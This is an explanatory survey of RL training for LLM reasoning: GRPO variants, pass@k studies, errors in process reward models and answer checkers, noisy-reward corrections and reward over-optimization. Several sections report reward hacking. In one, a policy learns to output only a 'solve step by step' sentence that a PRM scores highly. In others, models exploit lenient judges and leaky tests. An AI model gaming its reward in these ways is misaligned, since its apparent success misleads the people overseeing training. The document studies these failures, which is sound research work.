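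Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny length penalty into a large one. If all four rollouts in a group are right, but one runs 41 tokens into the penalty zone and has 0.01 deducted from its reward, the standard deviation is about 0.004. That rollout's advantage is −1.73, the same as a wrong answer would get if the other three were right. DAPO avoids this by dropping every group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

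### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

Even the exact gradient, with neither division, can favor right solutions that are already common. Suppose the policy solves the pen question by counting packs 40% of the time and by working out the unit price 2% of the time. The other 58% is spread over 58 different wrong solutions at 1% each. To keep the calculation simple, give each complete solution its own adjustable score, with its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient for solution y's score is

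π(y) · (R(y) − p),

where π(y) is its probability and p = 0.42 is the success rate. One step of size 1 has this effect:

| Solution | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting packs (right) | +0.2320 | 40% | 45.8% |
| Unit price (right) | +0.0116 | 2% | 1.8% |
| All wrong solutions | −0.0042 each | 58% | 52.4% |

The unit-price method becomes less likely even though it earns full reward every time. Its score rises, but the score for counting packs rises so much more that all the other solutions lose probability. Solutions share parameters in a real model, so the effect needs to be measured there.

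He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, measured which correct proofs GRPO makes more likely. They used Lean, a language in which a program can verify a complete proof, so a lucky guess gets no reward. They ranked the proofs the model had sampled for 800 training problems by their probability before training. GRPO often raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the rarest correct ones, a pattern they call rank bias. They attribute it to the way the optimizer makes its updates, since they note that GRPO's objective doesn't inherently favour likely solutions.

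GRPO's cap on updates also makes it harder to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. With the usual limit of 20%, one round of updates can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to about 0.012 before the incentive to raise it further disappears. A token at 0.9 never reaches its limit, because the limit would be a probability of 1.08. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28%, which made solutions more varied and increased the AIME score from 36 to 38.

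He and colleagues also changed the reward. Among 32 sampled proofs, a correct proof gets a reward of about 0.75 if it is the most probable and close to 1 if it is the least probable. Wrong proofs get 0. Correctness doesn't always decide the direction of each update, although they write that it does. If 31 of the 32 proofs are correct, the average reward is about 0.84, so the most probable correct proofs get a negative advantage. This may help to keep proofs varied, but it also discourages some valid ones.

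A second remedy is to make several passes over the same batch. Once the likely proofs reach the cap, later passes train the model on the others. With 32 attempts at each of 9,600 training problems, the untrained model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and GRPO with both remedies 8,065. The improved runs also had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but a run with only that change gained little over the untrained model. All the proofs were short, at most 512 tokens, and He and colleagues leave long reasoning to future work.

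*CoRPO* (2025) cites evidence from Zhu and colleagues that penalizing only wrong solutions preserves variety, while reinforcing only right ones reduces it. In the pen example, if only the scores of wrong solutions fall, counting packs and working out the unit price gain probability in the same proportion, so the balance between them stays the same.

### Whether training adds new abilities

If training mainly strengthens solutions that are already common, it may not teach a model to solve anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k rollouts is right. For a question with success rate p, the expected value is

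1 − (1 − p)^k.

Unlike best-of-N, pass@k doesn't require a scorer to pick out the right rollout. Large values of k make rare successes easier to detect. Raising the probability that a single rollout succeeds from 1/512 to 1.2/512 adds only 0.04 percentage points to pass@1, but it raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better at pass@1, but the original models overtook them at pass@k when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher before RLVR than after it at k = 128. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

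Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256. Suppose it changes a model's success rate from 50% to 90% on one question and from 2% to 0% on another. Averaged over the two questions, pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models find right answers more efficiently but doesn't give them new ways of reasoning. The original model could solve almost every AIME problem that the trained model could. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this test covered only two problems. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k.

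Six training algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, left similar gaps between the trained model's pass@1 and the original's pass@256, ranging from 42.6 to 43.9 points on held-out questions of the same kind. So correcting the length weighting, as DAPO does, is not enough to close the gap. Sampling more randomly from the trained model didn't restore its lost coverage either.

When a model rarely gets a mathematics problem right, its correct answers may be guesses, which makes pass@k a weaker test of reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, and they also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test.

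He and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that sharpening isn't inevitable. Their full method raised the original model's pass@128 on held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. DeepSeek's prover, trained from the same model with GRPO, reached 87.5%, so even GRPO doesn't always reduce pass@128. The original model might still overtake both at a larger k.

The DAPO team report that checking and backtracking were almost absent early in training and appeared later. Liu and colleagues found such behavior in almost every base model they examined, including the one from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Training could therefore have made an existing but rare behavior common.

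A claim that a solution was "already in" the original model also needs a limit on the number of attempts. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts even random text would contain a correct solution. Suppose a problem needs two steps that the model finds independently, each once in a thousand attempts, so that it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training on other problems raises each step's chance to 1/2, the model will solve this one a quarter of the time. Whether that counts as sharpening or as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, but in practice the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

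This also suggests that the choice of training questions matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of training questions, can take a model beyond its original abilities. Yue and colleagues mostly studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained with the methods of early 2025. They found that sampling 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 slightly improved pass@k, but left open whether a model given much more training would eventually overtake the original.

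## Scorers and answer checks that approve faulty work

The previous section assumed an answer checker that never makes a mistake. Real scorers do make mistakes, whether the scorer is a PRM, a language model acting as a judge, a program that compares answers or a suite of tests for code. Two rates describe how often:

- α, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong items that the scorer approves.
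- β, the false negative rate, is the share of right items that it rejects.

A scorer's verdict is "wrong" only if it is incorrect by the scorer's own standard. An answer checker that accepts rollout B, which gets the right price for the pens by an invalid subtraction, is not wrong, because it checks only the answer. A PRM that approves the subtraction as valid gives a false positive, and a program that rejects "8.00" because the reference answer is "8" gives a false negative.

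Tests for code can approve faulty programs in the same way. If the task is to handle any price but every test uses a price of 2 dollars for 3 pens, a program that uses B's method passes them all, which is a false positive.

The harm depends on how many items are wrong to begin with. Suppose α is 10% and β is zero. If half of a policy's solutions are right, 91% of the approved ones are right. If only one in a hundred is right, 9% of the approved ones are. A scorer can therefore work well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, even if its error rates are the same on both.

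### Why PRMs approve wrong steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace over-approval to the training data. In PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of full solutions are. One wrong step makes a solution wrong, even if its other steps are correct. If each step independently had a 73.1% chance of being correct, about 15% of six-step solutions would have no wrong steps.

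Most process reward models (PRMs) learn by classifying one step at a time. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log of the probability that the PRM gave to the true label. When a PRM has no evidence about whether a step is correct, it minimizes this loss by predicting the base rate of correct steps, 0.73. This is above a cut-off of 1/2, so the PRM approves the step. If all the remaining steps count as incorrect, the evidence must favor "incorrect" by at least 2.7 to 1 before the PRM rejects a step.

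Agrawal and colleagues compare five scorers on PRMBench, the benchmark of inserted errors:

| Scorer | Correct steps approved | Incorrect steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |

The Qwen team's process reward model approves 69.3% of the incorrect steps. The paper describes over-approval as consistent across existing models, but GenPRM-7B tends to over-reject instead, rejecting nearly half of the correct steps.

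Imbalanced labels probably explain only part of the problem. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model rather than a PRM, still approves 42% of the incorrect steps. A more direct test in the paper was to fine-tune the Qwen PRM by ordinary step-by-step classification on 132,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect step. Although this data was perfectly balanced, the false positive rate fell only to 67.0%.

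### Learning from comparisons

The team's own method, PRISM, changes the loss as well. It trains the PRM on pairs of steps that continue the same text. If r₊ is the score of the correct step and r₋ the score of the incorrect one, the loss is

L = −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The contrastive loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, which it tries to widen. Suppose that after 12 / 3 = 4, the PRM gives 0.85 to the correct step, 4 × 2 = 8, and 0.80 to the incorrect step, 4 × 2 = 6. The ranking is already right, but cross-entropy would still push the incorrect step's score hard towards zero. Because the two steps are nearly the same text, this may also lower the correct step's score.

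PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The team increased this to about 220,000 by using later steps from a solution as incorrect continuations of earlier points. In the pen problem, 4 × 2 = 8 would count as an incorrect first step, because nothing has yet established the 4. This method needs no new human labels, but it teaches the PRM to reject steps for coming too early, which is different from being invalid.

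The team trained first on pairs with wide score gaps, then on pairs with narrow ones. They discarded pairs in which the PRM scored the incorrect step higher because they judged them too hard to learn from reliably. Those pairs are also the clearest examples of the over-approval that PRISM is meant to correct.

PRISM cut the Qwen PRM's false positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, while its false negative rate rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. The paper's precision figures imply that about 86% of the steps in the test are correct, so out of 1,000 steps, PRISM approves about 31 fewer incorrect ones and rejects about 72 more correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless call the rise in false negatives marginal. PRISM also had the better trade-off between the two errors across a range of cut-offs, so it does more than apply a stricter cut-off.

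The overall PRMBench score rose from 65.5 to 68.0. Most of this gain came from the simplicity category, which covers faults such as redundant steps. Its score rose from 52.1 to 59.7 by the last round of training. The soundness score was 71.0 before and after. One would expect this pattern if the added pairs mainly taught the PRM about the order and necessity of steps.

On ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, PRISM located more of the errors but accepted fewer sound solutions. On OlympiadBench problems, the share of sound solutions it accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%. Its F1 score rose slightly on school problems and fell on the three harder parts of the benchmark.

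When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, using PRISM as the reward instead of the original PRM raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, but lowered it slightly on two other benchmarks. The comparison leaves out the model's accuracy before training and its accuracy when trained with an answer checker, so it doesn't show whether either PRM is a good reward.

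### A ceiling on best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues care most about false positives because of what they do to best-of-N. Suppose a scorer gives only a yes or a no, and the program picks at random among the approved solutions. If a share p of the policy's solutions is right, the share that is both right and approved is p(1 − β), and the share that is wrong and approved is (1 − p)α. With enough samples, at least one solution is almost certain to get a yes. The chance that the chosen solution is right then approaches

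p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

With no false negatives, this becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

More sampling can't raise accuracy above this ceiling, because the number of wrong approved solutions grows in proportion to the number of right ones. With p = 0.3, lowering α from 0.693 to 0.471 raises the ceiling from 0.38 to 0.48. For a question that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, the ceiling is about 0.02 even at the lower α.

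The paper concludes that false positives cap performance while false negatives only delay it. This is true when the false positive rate α is zero, because the ceiling is then 1 for any false negative rate β below 1. When α is above zero, the ceiling depends on α/(1 − β), so false negatives lower it too. The ceiling rises from 0.37 to 0.44 when calculated with PRISM's measured false negative rates, a smaller gain than the simple formula gives.

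These figures are only illustrative, because PRMBench measures errors per step and the theorem concerns errors per solution. The ceiling is the same in both cases if the scorer approves a solution only when it approves every step, its errors at different steps are independent, and each wrong solution has exactly one incorrect step. A wrong solution then differs from a sound one of equal length at a single step, so the ratio α/(1 − β) is the same for solutions as for steps. But the scorer approves a much smaller share of solutions than of steps. A sound ten-step solution passes 65% of the time with the original PRM and 26% of the time with PRISM, so best-of-N needs more samples to get near the ceiling.

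A process reward model (PRM) gives graded scores, and best-of-N sampling picks the solution with the highest score. As N grows, the result depends more on the few solutions that score highest. A PRM can therefore choose badly despite a low false positive rate if a rare kind of wrong solution gets the top score. It can also choose well despite a high rate, provided most of the top-scoring solutions are correct.

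### Scorers that find too much fault

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found that many scorers were instead too critical on a test called FlawedPositiveBench. The test uses the ProcessBench solutions that reach right answers and asks scorers to flag those with an invalid step. The scorers caught most of the flawed solutions but also flagged sound ones, often for minor faults such as an unsimplified fraction.

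| Scorer | Flawed solutions flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 83.5% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 91.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 97.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.8% | 85.1% |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B | 91.4% | 87.5% |

The scorer in the top row is the same PRM that approved 69.3% of the incorrect steps on PRMBench. Much of its apparent harshness here could come from counting solutions instead of steps, since a single rejected step may be enough to flag a solution. If its errors were independent and occurred at its PRMBench rates, the PRM would flag 35% of ten-step solutions with no incorrect steps and 53% of those with one, often because it rejected a correct step.

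Flagging a flawed solution is also easier than finding the flaw. The Qwen team's PRMs often failed to locate the faulty step in solutions of this kind, so some of the flags in the table were probably triggered by the wrong step.

The proportion of flawed solutions in the test affects the right-hand column. If 30 of every 100 solutions were flawed, Qwen3-4B-Instruct would flag 29 of those and 13 of the 70 sound ones. Nearly all its errors would be false alarms, even though it would accept 81% of the sound solutions. If flawed solutions were rarer, a smaller share of its flags would be correct, although it would be no worse at telling flawed solutions from sound ones.

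PRMBench and ProcessBench also apply different standards. PRMBench counts some true but redundant steps as errors, so a PRM that checks only validity will approve them and look lenient. PRMBench's errors are also artificial, while those in ProcessBench are not. Neither paper separates the effects of these two differences, but together they could explain the apparent conflict. The useful figures for a developer are the PRM's rates of false approval and false rejection, measured on whole solutions from the policy being trained.

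Training can reduce over-criticism. Ding and colleagues built FAPO-GenRM-4B by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using labels from the larger Qwen3-32B. The reward was 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When the model correctly flagged a solution, they subtracted |t̂ − t|/n from the reward, where t̂ is the step the model blamed, t is the step labelled as the error and n is the number of steps. A correct flag therefore got a lower reward if it blamed the wrong step. The trained model flagged slightly fewer flawed solutions than before, but a much larger share of its flags were right. The team then used it to penalize flawed solutions while training a policy.

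### Errors that cancel and errors that pay

Answer checkers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Xu and colleagues in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were right. This figure differs from the false negative rate (β), which is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, a figure of 38% implies a β of 61% when the policy is right half the time and 15% when it is right 80% of the time.

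Some errors do surprisingly little harm. Suppose the checker errs at random, with the same α for every wrong solution and the same β for every right one. A policy that is right with probability p has an expected reward of

p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = α + (1 − α − β)p.

If a checker approves a fraction α of wrong answers and rejects a fraction β of right ones, and the policy can change only its share of right answers, p, then the expected reward is α + (1 − α − β)p. As long as α + β is below 1, the policy that maximizes this noisy reward also maximizes p. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7p, and its gradient is 0.7 times the true one. If α + β exceeded 1, the gradient would change sign and training would favor wrong answers.

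The noise still causes spurious updates. When all eight rollouts in a GRPO group are wrong, a perfect checker gives them all an advantage of zero. With α = 0.1, there is a 57% chance that the checker accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. These updates cancel over many groups because the checker accepts a different wrong solution each time.

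A checker's errors don't cancel out when they depend on something the policy can control. Language models used as judges are prone to such errors. Cai and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which judges such as GPT-4o wrongly accepted between 35% and 66.8% of incorrect answers that began with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

Suppose a judge with β = 0.2 accepts half of the wrong answers that open with such a phrase and a tenth of the others. A policy that is right 30% of the time has an expected reward of 0.31 without the phrase and 0.59 with it. To gain as much without the phrase, it would have to be right 70% of the time. The phrase is far easier to learn, and rollouts that contain it on average reinforce it. In general, if α(y) is the chance that the scorer accepts a wrong solution y, the policy can raise its reward by shifting towards wrong solutions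 with high α(y). This is reward misalignment, because the reward now has a different target, and more rollouts only make training approach that target more reliably.

### Correcting for a noisy checker

Cai and colleagues derive two corrections for errors of the random kind. Let R̃ be the checker's verdict, 1 or 0. The backward correction replaces it with

R̂ = (R̃ − α) / (1 − α − β).

With a false positive rate of α = 0.1 and a false negative rate of β = 0.2, an accepted rollout gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right solutions then average 1 and wrong ones average 0. The method needs good estimates of both rates, and when α + β is close to 1, dividing by 1 − α − β magnifies the noise.

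The forward correction needs only β. It weights accepted rollouts by β and rejected ones by β − 1, here +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0 for right solutions and −0.7 for wrong ones, so the expected update points in the same direction as the true gradient.

Neither correction has any effect in ordinary GRPO, because each one only shifts and rescales the verdicts, and standardising the rewards within a group undoes both. The team therefore skipped the standardisation and used the corrected values as advantages. In the forward version, a group whose eight rollouts are all rejected produces an update, whereas ordinary GRPO would produce none.

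Random errors leave the expected direction of the update unchanged, so the forward correction has no bias to remove. Its benefit might come from dropping GRPO's standardisation instead of from accounting for the noise. This fits with the finding that accuracy barely changed when the team gave the method false negative rates above and below the true value of 0.2. A run with perfect rewards and the same fixed advantages would help separate the two explanations.

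In the experiments with real checkers, a rule-based program gave the main reward. In some runs, TinyV, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, heard "appeals" by re-examining rejected answers. The table gives the average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Rules only | Judge only | Rules and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
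| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Training on the judge's verdicts alone worked less well than training on the rules for all four models, and it left the Llama model worse than before training. Appeals alone also hurt three of the four, even though they should rescue correct answers. Perhaps the judge also approved some wrong answers and the policies learned to produce more of them, but the table doesn't test this.

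Cai and colleagues also simulated errors that depend on an answer's format. The checker rejected 45% of right answers in some formats and 5% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without a correction and reached 31.9% with the forward correction. When errors depend more closely on style, they show that a bias remains, equal to the covariance between the checker's errors and the direction of the update among equally correct solutions. They recommend making the checker more robust in such cases.

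### Tests that accept wrong programs

A weak test suite gives the same wrong result every time it runs on the same program, so its errors never average out. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026; not the Zhang of the credit assignment survey) measured how such errors affect training. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing them in writing before collecting the data.

The study used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. Two sets of GRPO runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. The reward came from the original tests in one set of runs and from the extra tests in the other.

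Training with the weak tests did little measurable damage to the models' ability. On 292 held-out tasks scored with extra tests, models trained on the stronger suite scored 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the weak one. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5. However, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points.

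Correct programs can also fail the extra tests, so Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that had earned the weak suite's reward but failed those tests. The audit verified 47.57% as wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected, programs that failed on inputs that broke the task's rules, and programs that ran out of time or memory. The estimate fell from 68.84% as Zhang identified more of these cases. This part of the study was exploratory. Repeating it with two other small models gave 45.37% and 62.78%, though Zhang warns that the audit behind the higher figure was the least thorough.

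A check run before training largely predicted on which tasks disputed programs would be rewarded, meaning programs that pass the weak test suite but fail the extra tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and measured the disputed share of those that passed the weak suite. During training, disputed programs made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on tasks the check had marked as leaky, and 2.1% on the others. The rank correlation between the share measured before training and the share during training was 0.80.

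The share of disputed programs was near its long-run level from the first steps and stayed flat, but it should have grown if the policy had learned to exploit the weak tests. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs in most of the cases Zhang examined. The 55 programs in the largest group of wrong programs from a single task were all different, so the policy hadn't settled on one trick. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and didn't teach it new ones. This conclusion is exploratory. A preregistered extension to 800 steps with the two other models also found no growth in the share of disputed programs, but the test was too weak to rule out growth for one of them.

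The way GRPO calculates advantage helps to explain the result. When a group contains both right programs and wrong ones that pass, they all get the same advantage, so the policy isn't trained to prefer the wrong ones. The danger is in groups where every passing program is wrong. In 11.9% of the Qwen model's groups with at least one passing program, the extra tests rejected every passing program, so all the positive advantage went to disputed programs.

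The flat curve is consistent with the calculation about the judge's favorite phrase. Training can only reinforce what the policy samples, and one phrase works on every question, whereas a gap in one task's tests rewards only certain programs for that task. Systematic errors can be much worse in other settings. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false positives caused results ranging from a poor plateau to collapse, while random ones didn't. The leaky-test study covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and short training runs. A more capable policy might find and repeat errors that these models didn't.

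Stronger policies may also make errors that are harder for judges to spot. In a separate exploratory test, Zhang asked two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to tell correct programs from incorrect ones that had passed the weak tests. Each score is the chance that a judge ranks a random correct program above a random incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.894 and 0.786 on programs by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 0.617 and 0.639 on their own. They did about as badly on each other's programs, so the low scores seem to come more from the programs being hard to judge than from leniency towards their own work.

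## Scorers faced with unfamiliar solutions

A scorer's error rates hold only for solutions like the ones used to measure them. A PRM is trained on particular models' solutions to particular questions. Under distribution shift, the solutions it later scores come from a different probability distribution. Its average error on the first distribution can be low even if it often misjudges solutions that were rare there and are common now.

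Process reward models (PRMs) have to score unfamiliar solutions partly because developers use them with new models. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports that PRMs trained on a weaker model's solutions helped less when scoring a stronger model's solutions, and that some reward hacking appeared.

Reinforcement learning itself causes further shift, because every update changes the solutions that the PRM must score next. As Pan and colleagues point out, the PRM then has to extrapolate far beyond its training data. Training also moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, including solutions that the PRM overrates.

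### Why high scores are overestimates

Suppose three solutions all have a true quality of 0.6, and a scorer's errors on them are −0.2, 0 and +0.2. The errors average zero, but best-of-3 picks the overestimated solution, which scores 0.8. Reinforcement learning also favors overestimated solutions, but more gradually.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case. Let the score be the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed around zero. Among solutions with score s, the average true quality is

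s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and noise vary equally, solutions that score 3 have an average quality of 1.5. The selected solutions are therefore worse on average than their scores, but selecting by score isn't harmful here, because higher-scoring solutions are still better on average.

Quality can fall when the errors are larger on unfamiliar solutions. Suppose 99% of solutions are familiar, with an average quality of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are unfamiliar and bad, with a quality of −1, and the scoring errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. A program keeps only the solutions that score above a cut-off:

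| Cut-off | Unfamiliar share of those kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | −0.01 |
| 2 | 4% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 74% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 98% | −0.9 |

Selecting solutions by score helps up to a cut-off of about 3. Above that, most of the solutions that pass have badly wrong scores.

### Measuring over-optimization

To observe this in a real model, researchers need to know the true quality of many outputs, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or by PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

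The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. This is over-optimization. To measure how far the policy had moved, the team used the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's outputs y, where π is the new policy and π₀ the original. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 when N is 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

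- d(α − βd) for best-of-N;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gain and β the later loss. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance and the height. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then held in tests up to N = 60,000.

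They expect unfamiliar outputs to be the main cause of the fall, because simple noise could not produce one. They did not test that explanation separately.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much extra data helps. Their gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In a simplified model of the problem, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

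σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), further optimization has nothing left to gain. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that limit by only about 6.2.

In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but on either curve each doubling of the data adds little. The prompts covered many topics besides mathematics and code, and the team did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, so applying these figures to PRMs is an extrapolation.

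### Training against a PRM

For reasoning, the proxy reward rises in the same way, but the true reward doesn't always rise before it falls. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2024 AIME problems using GRPO, with PRM scores as the only reward. With a Skywork PRM, the average score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write only a sentence promising to solve the problem step by step.

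The team also tested how much of the Skywork score depended on style. On 2025 AIME problems, the trained policy's solutions averaged 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the original policy's. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered their average to 0.472, so Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% survived rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that this remaining gain is hardly evidence of better reasoning.

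These problems were too hard for the policy from the beginning. When almost no solution is right, almost every high score is an overestimate, and training has little sound reasoning to reinforce. PURE, the method that judges a solution by its worst step, also used PRM scores alone, but on easier problems. Its models improved before they began to exploit the PRM. The Tiwari runs are good evidence that a rising PRM score can't replace a check on accuracy, but weaker evidence about how long a PRM stays useful on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

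### One PRM and seven models

Solutions can also be unfamiliar because newer models write differently. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., 2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to guide seven models, of which four were standard mathematical models that write short, direct solutions and three were reasoning models that think at length before they answer. At each step, the model wrote five candidate continuations, each ending at a blank line, and continued from the one with the highest PRM score.

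The table gives accuracy in percent, first for a single unguided attempt and then with the PRM:

| Model | Kind | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | standard | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | standard | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | standard | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | standard | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
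| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | reasoning | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | reasoning | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |

The standard models improved in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 6.9 points. The reasoning models got worse in eight of nine. In the ninth, DeepSeek's model gained 17.5 points on OlympiadBench, the largest gain in the table. This result contradicts the paper's claim that the PRM consistently fails to help reasoning models, and the paper doesn't explain it. With that result included, the reasoning models' average change is almost exactly zero.

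Most of the losses are small, and a single score in this range has a standard error of about 2 points on a 500-question test. The evidence that this PRM harms reasoning models is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it helps standard models more reliably.

The difference may also reflect how much room each model had to improve. The paper reports how often at least one of four complete solutions was right. For Qwen3-8B on MATH500 this was 75%, only a point above its single-attempt accuracy, so even a perfect choice among the four would have gained almost nothing. For Mathstral it was 58%, which was 18 points above its single-attempt accuracy. But DeepSeek's reasoning model had 11 points to gain on MATH500 and still lost accuracy, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the whole difference.

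The unguided scores are another reason for caution. DeepSeek reported 89.1% on MATH-500 for the same distilled model, compared with 54% here. Perhaps many long solutions were cut short or their answers were misread.

DeepSeekMath's developers trained it with reinforcement learning but not to think at length, and the PRM helped it on all three benchmarks. Dontsov and colleagues suggest that thinking style, rather than reinforcement learning itself, explains whether the PRM helps, though they base this on only one model.

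### What the PRM's internal activity suggests

To look for the cause inside the PRM, the team recorded its internal activity at every layer on 12,000 steps from each model. They then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict the PRM's final score from the activity at a single layer. On steps from standard models, the probes predicted almost nothing from the early layers, and their accuracy rose gradually to a peak in the second half of the network. On steps from reasoning models, the probes explained over 60% of the variation in scores from the second layer onward.

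Early layers mostly carry information about individual words and symbols, so this pattern fits a PRM that scores reasoning traces by their surface features. However, the probes measure how easy a score is to predict, not whether it is right. They also don't show that the PRM uses the information they detect.

The team then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case 60 at a time out of 32,768. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize. At layer 15 of 28, the team found 50 features that were consistently more active on reasoning models' text than on standard models' text. Of these, 40 responded to formatting such as spacing, punctuation and unusual characters, and the other ten to mathematical content or the way people discuss it.

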